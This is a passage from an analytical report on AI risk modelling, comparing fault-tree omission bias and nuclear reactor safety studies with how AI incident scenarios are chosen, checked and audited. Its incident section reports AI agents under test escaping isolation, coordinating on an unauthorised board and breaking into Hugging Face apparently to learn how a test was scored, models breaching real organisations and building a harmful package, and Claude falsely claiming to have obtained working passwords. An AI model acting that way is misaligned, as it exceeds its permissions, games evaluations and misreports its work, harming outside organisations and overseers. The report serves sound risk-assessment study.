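The usual explanation is availability. People judge a cause as common if examples come to mind easily, and a cause left off the tree does not come to mind. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against two alternatives. The first was ambiguity, meaning that people can file the same cause under a named branch or under "other". The second was credibility, meaning that people may assume whoever drew the tree included every important cause. Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity added to it, but they could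 not trace any of the error to credibility.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the missing branches.

A note saying "this list is not exhaustive" is weak protection in an AI risk model, because the students had read much the same warning and still underestimated what was missing. Experts who see a short list of attacks and then estimate a residual term will probably make it too small. In the car experiments, it should have been two to three times larger. Asking experts for the total before they see the list would avoid some of this error, although they would still forget some causes. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with security specialists and a list of cyberattacks, which would be cheap to do.

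### The reactor study and Three Mile Island

In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, which made plutonium for American weapons, proposed calculating the chance of a reactor disaster from the chain of small malfunctions that would lead to it. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that the company concluded eight months later that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure. Its statisticians also did not know the reactors, and its engineers did not know statistics.

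American regulators relied on a list of "credible" accidents that every reactor had to withstand, such as a loss of outside power. Designers could ignore a meteor strike because it was considered possible but not credible.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, often called WASH-1400, replaced this list with a systematic search. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led more than 50 people for over three years. The team started with events that could cause an accident, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They used fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail. Their central estimate for the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

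Even this large study covered only a selection of the possible accidents. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first fault to a final outcome, so every method of analysis selects a subset small enough to handle. They considered mathematical completeness "conceptually impossible". In their view, the important question is whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions.

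This is a sensible standard, but Lewis and colleagues doubted that the study met it. They were not convinced by the Rasmussen team's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed negligibly to the risk. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without estimating how much uncertainty this added.

The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error, a factor of five, was too narrow. Slovic and colleagues relate this to a general tendency to set ranges too narrowly. When people set a range that should have a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20 to 50% of the time. Seven internationally known engineers once gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment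 would fail, and none of the ranges contained it. The reactor team had set its ranges by the same procedure.

Lewis and colleagues were especially critical of how the team handled common-cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. In one type of reactor, each control rod had about a one in 10,000 chance of failing. For three neighbouring rods failing together, the team calculated a lower bound by assuming that the failures were independent, and an upper bound by assuming that all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does. It then took the geometric mean:

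$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been about 500 times higher than the study's figure. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". However, a later estimate for the reactor's whole shutdown system, based on operating experience, was only four to five times higher than the study's.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, less than seven months after the review. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped and the reactor shut down as designed. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and roughly half the core melted.

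There is a good case that the study had pointed to this kind of accident. It had found that transients (disturbances in normal running), small losses of coolant and human errors were important contributors to the risk, and Three Mile Island combined the three. Lewis and colleagues had complained before the accident that the regulator's research and rule-making did not adequately reflect that finding. On this reading, the list was good but the regulator did not make proper use of it.

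It is also reasonable to say that the study missed the accident. Poor training and a badly designed control room led the operators to misdiagnose the reactor's problems repeatedly, and Slovic and colleagues use the accident as their example of experts failing to consider how human errors can affect a technical system. The reactor also differed in design from the two the study had examined. The study had therefore foreseen the class of accident but not the particular scenario, and a regulator needs a fairly specific scenario to know which training or instrument to improve.

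The accident alone could not refute the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. At about the time of the review, the regulator's staff counted 659 reactor-years of experience with this general type of reactor in the United States and abroad. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 3%, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. At five times that rate, the top of the study's margin of error, the chance is about 15%. The accident was therefore nearly five times as probable at the higher rate, which is a good reason to move the estimate towards it.

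A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 is clearer evidence that the list had a gap. It damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. The final version of the study, which came out after the fire, analysed it but still rated fires as a negligible part of the risk.

In 1982 the regulator published a review of 19,400 reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, analysts examined 529 of the reports in detail, classed 169 as possible forerunners of a severe accident and found 52 significant. They ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The ranking itself came from a risk model, but the fire was the kind of event that the earlier study had dismissed.

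### AI incidents and the published lists

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions.

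SaferAI published its nine cyber risk models a month later, and the espionage model showed no uplift from the best AI systems of late 2025. The comparison is fair because the language model that stood in for the experts was released in September 2025, so its training data could not have included the campaign.

The campaign makes the estimate harder to believe but does not show that it was wrong. A capable group found AI useful enough to build an operation around it, but the campaign does not show what the same group would have achieved with human hackers. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, which is the sort of problem the simulated experts had predicted.

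SaferAI's scenario also assumes an attacker with about 1,000 specialists. If AI carries out most of the tasks, a much smaller team might run a similar campaign, and the team's RAND grade would be a poor guide to what it could do.

The 2026 incidents match the lists less closely. METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face of 11 to 13 July and published its findings in August. About 1,200 of the OpenAI agents under test, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

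At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. One of the models made a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests.

Anthropic's 2025 sabotage pathways are less specific than SaferAI's scenarios, but they still assume a model working against its developer's intentions. The last column of the table covers the thresholds that members of the Frontier Model Forum have adopted for cyberattacks. These thresholds describe an ability without specifying a target.

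| Event | SaferAI's nine scenarios | Anthropic's 2025 pathways | Forum members' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Mostly: attacker and target fit, but the method assumes human hackers | No, because people directed it | Largely: AI that carries out whole attacks |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, because every attacker is human | Partly: unauthorised activity inside the developer is listed, but breaking into another company to study a test is not | Yes, as an ability |
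| Breaches during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google | No, because every attacker is human | Doubtful: a faulty test setup is not sabotage | Yes, as an ability |

The broadest entries match every event because they contain so little detail. OpenAI could have learned from a threshold for AI that carries out whole attacks that its agents might be able to break into another company, but not that they might do so during a test to learn about the scoring. SaferAI's scenarios are specific enough to estimate, so real events can easily fall outside them. Three Mile Island raised the same difficulty. An analyst can make almost any list look good or bad by deciding afterwards how broadly to read its entries.

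The Hugging Face break-in also casts doubt on Anthropic's decision to leave cheating on coding tests out of its sabotage report. If METR is right about the agents' aim, their interest in how a test was scored led them to attack an outside company. The report covered Anthropic's own model and made no forecast about OpenAI's agents, but the next scenario list should probably include cheating on tests as a possible first step in a pathway.

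The incident also gives modellers some evidence on how to count AI attackers. The 1,200 agents shared a message board and very probably much of their training, but about 500 did not join the attack, so it would be wrong to count them as either independent actors or a single one. A model of such an event needs to include at least the chance that an attack starts and the share of agents that then take part.

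### What a handful of incidents can settle

None of these lists claimed that anything was impossible, so an incident doesn't refute them just by happening. SaferAI's team argued that novel attacks would cause a fairly small part of the harm over the following year. Several break-ins by AI agents are compatible with that if they do little damage compared with ordinary ransomware, but a single break-in that cost billions would not be.

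Checking an estimate of uplift takes many more events. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model predicts ten successful espionage campaigns next year and another predicts 15. If analysts then count 13, the probability of that result is 7.3% under the forecast of ten and 9.6% under the forecast of 15. Even a full year of perfect records would therefore favour the higher forecast by only 1.3 to one. Real records are far from complete, because successful spies are rarely caught.

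The table's five disclosures, two by Anthropic and one each by OpenAI, Meta and Google, are too few to reliably estimate what share of events SaferAI's scenarios cover. Only the espionage campaign fits one of the scenarios reasonably well. Even if the five were a random sample, one match in five would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a list that covered anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% of such events. A risk model also requires the share of harm covered, rather than the share of events.

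The five incidents are not a random sample. Anthropic could see the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. A group running a freely downloadable model on its own computers would leave no such trace. Developers also watch their tests more closely than most companies watch their networks, so incidents during tests are probably overrepresented.

Incidents can also become public long after they happen. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, but it disclosed them only at the end of July, two weeks after Hugging Face announced its own. An analyst who checked the public record in June would have found none of them. OpenAI staff identified the company's own agents as the likely attackers four days after the victim disclosed the attack.

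People who build scenario lists from reported events inherit this selection. Slovic and colleagues describe a count of articles in two American newspapers, which ran about three times as many articles about homicide as about disease, although diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. When people estimated how many die of each cause, their answers closely followed the newspapers' coverage. AI agents escaping from a test make a better story than fraudsters using AI to write slightly more convincing emails, but the fraudsters may well do more damage.

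Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from cases that a company chose to describe or a victim noticed. The nuclear regulator's 1982 review suffered less from this problem because it began with 19,400 reports, most of them about minor faults, from which analysts then chose the 52 significant ones. Reports of small AI failures, such as an agent that tried and failed to leave its test environment, would help modellers better estimate how often the early steps of a pathway occur.

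Modellers will presumably now add AI agents that break out of tests to their lists, and they should, but they may stop there. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study of people living on flood plains, who seemed to treat the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses they needed to worry about. Earthquake insurance sales similarly rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as people forget.

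## Who chooses the scenarios and how the choice can be checked

Gaps in a scenario list can arise innocently, from poor recall or the influence of news coverage, but they can also reflect the interests of the people who draw it up. These people often have a stake in the total risk estimate. A developer whose estimate exceeds its risk tolerance may have to delay a release or pay for more safeguards, so it gains from a shorter list. A group that wants stricter regulation gains from a more frightening list.

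### Lowering a total without changing a number

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team believes its new model would add $750 million a year in harm through five kinds of incident, and the team's limit is $500 million.

| Scenario | Harm per year | What the team decides | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware against companies | $200 million | Keep it | $200 million |
| Fraud | $180 million | Narrow it to fraud against companies | $60 million |
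| Theft of personal data | $150 million | Defer it until better data exist | $0 |
| Sabotage by novices | $120 million | Call it implausible | $0 |
| AI agents that break out of tests | $100 million | Describe it in words in an annex | $0 |
| Total | $750 million | | $260 million |

The total drops to about half the limit, and every remaining figure is correct. No single decision would have been enough. A real team would usually make these decisions before estimating anything, so nobody would calculate the missing $490 million.

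Organisations have made real decisions like all four of these and published their reasons. SaferAI dropped attacks on infrastructure by hobbyists because it considered them unrealistic, and its phishing scenario covers deceived staff but not private individuals. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage in words rather than numbers. OpenAI kept autonomous replication out of its Tracked Categories because the threat models were not mature enough.

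There is no public evidence that any of the developers chose scenarios to lower a total risk estimate. That suspicion is inferred from their interests, and there is reason to be cautious about it, because SaferAI applied filters much like a developer's even though it has no AI model to release. Righetti also narrowed his bioterrorism scenario drastically, and he told readers to treat the result as a lower bound.

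Ordinary working habits can produce the same omissions. Touzet and colleagues observe that analysts choose what to quantify based more on which measurements are available than on which risks matter most. A team may defer a scenario only because nobody has built a benchmark for it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, recommends a systematic qualitative treatment where a numerical estimate would have unacceptably large error bars. A company that followed this advice would put some risks in a qualitative annex in good faith. It could still tie safeguards to them, since the memo proposes treating the full scenario as the top tier of risk and a partial version of it as a lower tier.

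The case against letting developers choose the scenarios rests mostly on argument. Caputo and colleagues write that companies might avoid proper risk management if it makes them less competitive, and they expect this pressure to be worst for the leading systems, which also carry the most risk. Jackson and colleagues write that companies have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present risks as low. Both claims are plausible, but neither work describes a company that left out a scenario for these reasons.

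Someone who wants a high total can get one just as easily, by adding a few unprecedented scenarios and choosing high probabilities for them. For example, a nationwide blackout that cost $100 billion would add $1 billion a year to the total if its yearly chance were one in 100, and $10 million if it were one in 10,000. There are no past cases to help choose between the two.

Touzet and colleagues work at SaferAI, which builds risk models, and they describe an option in which regulators require developers to build such models. SaferAI therefore has some interest in AI risk looking large. But it also published two scenarios in which the estimated risk fell with AI. Halstead and Righetti chose the worm scenario partly for its severity and said so.

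Outsiders can test a choice by asking whether the reason for dropping one scenario would also rule out scenarios the team kept. Righetti based his estimate of how many people would attempt an attack partly on two cases in thirty years. A company that relies on such thin evidence for one pathway can't easily justify dropping another for lack of data. To apply this test, outsiders need to know which scenarios the team dropped and why.

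### A record of dropped scenarios

American nuclear regulators ask for that information. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how a plant operator should handle gaps in its probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the type of model that the 1975 reactor study pioneered. It applies when the operator uses the model to support a request, such as permission to change its equipment. The guidance separates omissions the analysts know about, such as accidents during shutdown, from those nobody has recognised.

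For a known omission, the operator can extend the model or show that the missing item is too small to affect the decision. Some cases need no calculation, such as avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. The operator must document its reasons. According to Drouin and colleagues, it can't leave out a hazard just because the plant meets its design standards, since the remaining risk may still be too large to ignore. It also can't leave out an accident by assuming that staff would stop it. It has to estimate the chance that they would fail.

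Developers could easily give similar reasons for leaving out a pathway, such as that the safeguards comply with company policy or that monitoring would catch the problem. Neither reason would be enough under an equivalent rule.

If the operator needs a figure, the most cautious option is a bounding analysis, which combines the worst credible outcome with the highest credible likelihood. For example, it assumes that a possible human error always happens. The bound also has to cover the whole range of cases. Drouin and colleagues explain that an analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide is not a bound, because a smaller or larger break might be worse. SaferAI's two ransomware models have a similar gap because they skip mid-sized companies.

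Under the guidance, each accident sequence that an operator drops should contribute less than 1% of the yearly chance of core damage from its type of hazard, and all the dropped sequences together should contribute less than 5%. The second limit stops an operator from splitting a large sequence into pieces small enough to drop one by one.

In the earlier example with three pathways, the total was about 0.6% a year, so the limits would be 0.006% for any one omitted pathway and 0.03% for all omitted pathways combined. A team that wanted to leave out a pathway of 0.05% could split it into ten variants of 0.005%. Each variant would be below the individual limit, but together they would still add up to 0.05%, which is above the combined limit. Drouin and colleagues say that the individual limit then has to be lowered.

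With percentage limits, exaggerating one pathway makes it easier to drop others. If the team inflated a single pathway until the total reached 6%, the individual limit would rise to 0.06%, and the team could drop the real 0.05% pathway. Drouin and colleagues warn that deliberately high estimates can mask other contributors to the risk. Some of their limits are absolute, which avoids this problem. For example, an operator can drop an initiating event that it expects to occur less than once in 100 million years.

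The closer the estimated risk is to the acceptable limit, the more convincing the argument for each omission has to be. If an operator doesn't justify its omissions well enough, the regulator's staff will probably not accept the application as one based on risk estimates. The operator can also narrow its request to fit the model. For example, if the model doesn't cover fires, it can limit the change so that it doesn't affect equipment that protects against fires.

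Under this last option, a company with no estimate of what its agents might do on the open internet would have to release them without internet access. This would change developers' incentives, because leaving out a scenario would restrict what they could release, whereas now it only lowers their total risk estimate.

Someone outside the company who read a record like this could see all four decisions in the table. The record would also help people notice when a reason no longer applies. Drouin and colleagues give the example of an operator that ignores tornadoes because barriers protect the plant, and then temporarily moves a barrier. For AI, the equivalent might be a pathway that a company dismissed because its previous model was not capable enough.

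The record cannot include scenarios that nobody thought of. Drouin and colleagues leave these to other protections, such as safety margins. Bounds are also harder to set for AI than for reactors, where they can be based on physics and long experience. For hacking by novices, a strict bound would assume that a large share of all low-skilled hackers attack. The probability of loss of control has no obvious upper bound below 100%. Developers would have to model nearly every scenario or use less strict bounds, which again depend on their own judgement.

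A company may also have good reasons not to write things down. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that a developer could face lawsuits or bad publicity if it disclosed a scenario before having a safeguard for it. They suggested legal protection for disclosures made in good faith. A list of dropped attacks might also give criminals ideas, so participants suggested sharing general findings widely and reserving the details for trusted technical bodies.

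### Starting from the AI system

A record of dropped scenarios leaves out any scenario that was never a candidate. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, criticise current practice for testing selectively and not documenting its assumptions about which risks deserve priority. They propose starting with the properties of the AI system instead of a set of well-known attacks.

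The assessor works through "aspects" of the system in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings let it do) and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor considers what harm could follow if the system is good at something or bad at it, whether the aspect is a bottleneck for some harm, and how it interacts with the other aspects.

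The next step is to trace pathways to harm in both directions. For a hypothetical AI agent that manages hospital appointments, an assessor working forward from its access to the calendar might notice that it could cancel an urgent appointment by mistake. Working backward from harm to patients, the assessor might realise that a stranger could get the agent to cancel appointments by emailing it.

The assessor then rates each risk using the broad likelihood and severity bands mentioned earlier, and writes down the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

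This method makes it harder to leave out a whole class of harm unnoticed, because the omission would show up as a blank row. It also covers accidents and AI systems that act on their own, neither of which fits a list that starts with types of attacker. An assessor could have arrived at something like the Hugging Face break-in by combining hacking skill with network access, but would have been less likely to guess why the agents did it.

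The main objection is that the method produces far more scenarios than anyone can model. With only ten aspects in each of the four groups, there are 10,000 ways to choose one from each. At 15 minutes per combination, one person would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, before any detailed modelling began. Caputo and colleagues, including Wisakanto, accept that mapping every possible harm from general-purpose AI will be "difficult or impossible" and recommend starting with a core set of representative scenarios.

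Broad bands are a partial answer, since they take much less work than detailed models. Wisakanto and colleagues also describe their method as sampling hazards near each aspect, so it does not require every combination. But someone still chooses which hazards to sample, and a bias spread over hundreds of small choices may be harder for a reader to see than one in a list of nine attacks.

Bands also make it easy to understate the total probability. If 1,000 separate pathways each have a yearly probability of up to one in a million, their combined yearly probability could be as high as one in 1,000. A developer could truthfully say that every pathway is in the lowest band and still have a total far above its limit, so the report card has to show the sum. Someone other than the developer should also check the bands, because moving a scenario down one band can cut its estimate tenfold.

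### Scenarios set by regulators

Bank supervisors deal with the problem of self-interest by choosing the scenarios themselves. In 2009, American regulators tested whether 19 of the country's largest financial institutions had enough capital to get through the recession. They used the same two economic scenarios for all of them, one based on expected conditions and one worse. An adverse scenario from 2012 combined 13% unemployment, a 50% fall in share prices and a 21% fall in house prices. A bank that had lent heavily to home buyers could not choose a scenario in which house prices held up.

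In the European Union's 2014 round of bank stress tests, 24 of 123 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €24.2 billion. In the United States, the Federal Reserve can order a bank to suspend its planned payments to shareholders because of its test results.

A similar test for AI might have a public body write five attack scenarios and require every developer to estimate the damage with its own model. This would prevent companies from picking mild scenarios, and outsiders could compare the results. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, each developer writes its own scenarios. Governments may also be better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups and estimate what they can do, as Caputo and colleagues suggest.

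In a stress test, supervisors ask what would happen to a bank in a particular recession without estimating how likely that recession is, so the results can't be added up into a total risk and compared with a yearly tolerance. They also reveal little about other dangers. A bank vulnerable mainly to a sharp rise in interest rates could pass a test built around unemployment and falling prices. If the AI scenarios were public, a developer could train its model to refuse help with those five attacks and leave it just as useful for other attacks. Changing the scenarios each round would make this harder.

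Shared scenarios also give every company's risk model the same omissions. If the regulator left out AI agents that break out of test environments, no developer would have to estimate that risk, whereas now one of them might happen to include it.

Public bodies have interests too. Workshop participants discussed an institution modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, including many independent models. They liked the idea but noted that the panel works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious wording. In their view, its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change. AI developers and the governments that host them would probably put similar pressure on such a body.

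### Who builds the models and who checks them

Touzet and colleagues describe a division of labour in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them and regulators compare the results with a risk tolerance set in advance. Some workshop participants also thought that developers should produce at least the baseline models, which outside evaluators would then check, challenge or extend using their own information.

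The participants agreed less on which institution should do the checking. They considered insurers, product-testing laboratories and government standards bodies, and found none a perfect fit. They concluded that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also list randomly assigning evaluators as a research topic. If it worked, a developer couldn't look for a lenient evaluator, and a hostile evaluator couldn't choose its target.

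Even an independent evaluator can miss an omitted scenario if its task is too narrow. In 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, starting from pathways Anthropic had chosen, and investigated a real incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. Neither task required METR to write its own list of scenarios.

Reviewing a company's list can still expose pathways that are too narrow, as METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report did. The fault-tree experiments suggest that missing pathways are harder to notice. Evaluators could reduce this problem by writing their own list before they see the company's. Each difference between the two lists would then need an explanation.

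Nuclear regulators also rely partly on outside reviewers. An NRC regulatory guide describes how to show that a plant's basic risk model is good enough. When an operator follows it, NRC staff do not need to review the whole model in depth and can concentrate on key assumptions and relevant concerns that peer reviewers have raised. This saves a great deal of work, but an omission that the peer reviewers overlook is more likely to go unnoticed.

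Auditors also need a standard to judge a list against. Jackson and colleagues report that no objective criteria exist for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established ways of classifying attacks. So an auditor who thinks nine scenarios are too few cannot point to a rule the developer has broken. The nuclear limit of 5% for all omitted scenarios combined is one possible rule, but the auditor would first need at least a rough estimate of each omission's size.

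Using several models reduces the reliance on any one team's choices. Many of the workshop participants expected the field to need several models anyway, because different questions call for different models. A model that shows whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard would help most. If models built on different assumptions give similar estimates, people can have more confidence in the result, and if the estimates differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. Two models might also give different estimates of the yearly damage but rank three safeguards in the same order, and a company could then choose a safeguard without settling which estimate is right.

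The best way to catch selective lists is probably to have teams with opposing interests each write one. A developer and one of its critics are unlikely to leave out the same scenarios on purpose, so comparing their lists would reveal most deliberate omissions. It would not reveal a scenario that neither had thought of.

Combining the results into one figure is harder. If three developers' models each estimate the yearly harm at $1 billion and one critic's model estimates it at $9 billion, the average is $3 billion. With one developer and three critics, it would be $7 billion. Weather forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy. AI risk models have no comparable record, so whoever sets the weights could influence the total as much as whoever picks the scenarios.

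The paper's support for using several models also deserves some scrutiny, because people who developed each of the two approaches it compares helped write it. One approach is SaferAI's scenario models, and the other is based on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show how the probability of one event depends on others. However, the paper's reasons can be judged separately from who wrote it, and epidemiologists and climate scientists also combine models.

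Participants thought teams should revise their models when the evidence changes, for instance after the release of a much more capable system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not only on fixed dates. A developer might be slow to admit that its old list no longer fits. Participants proposed an independent body to collect incident reports, similar to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators. The incident reports could reveal a pathway that every list had missed, as long as the pathway caused minor incidents before a catastrophe.
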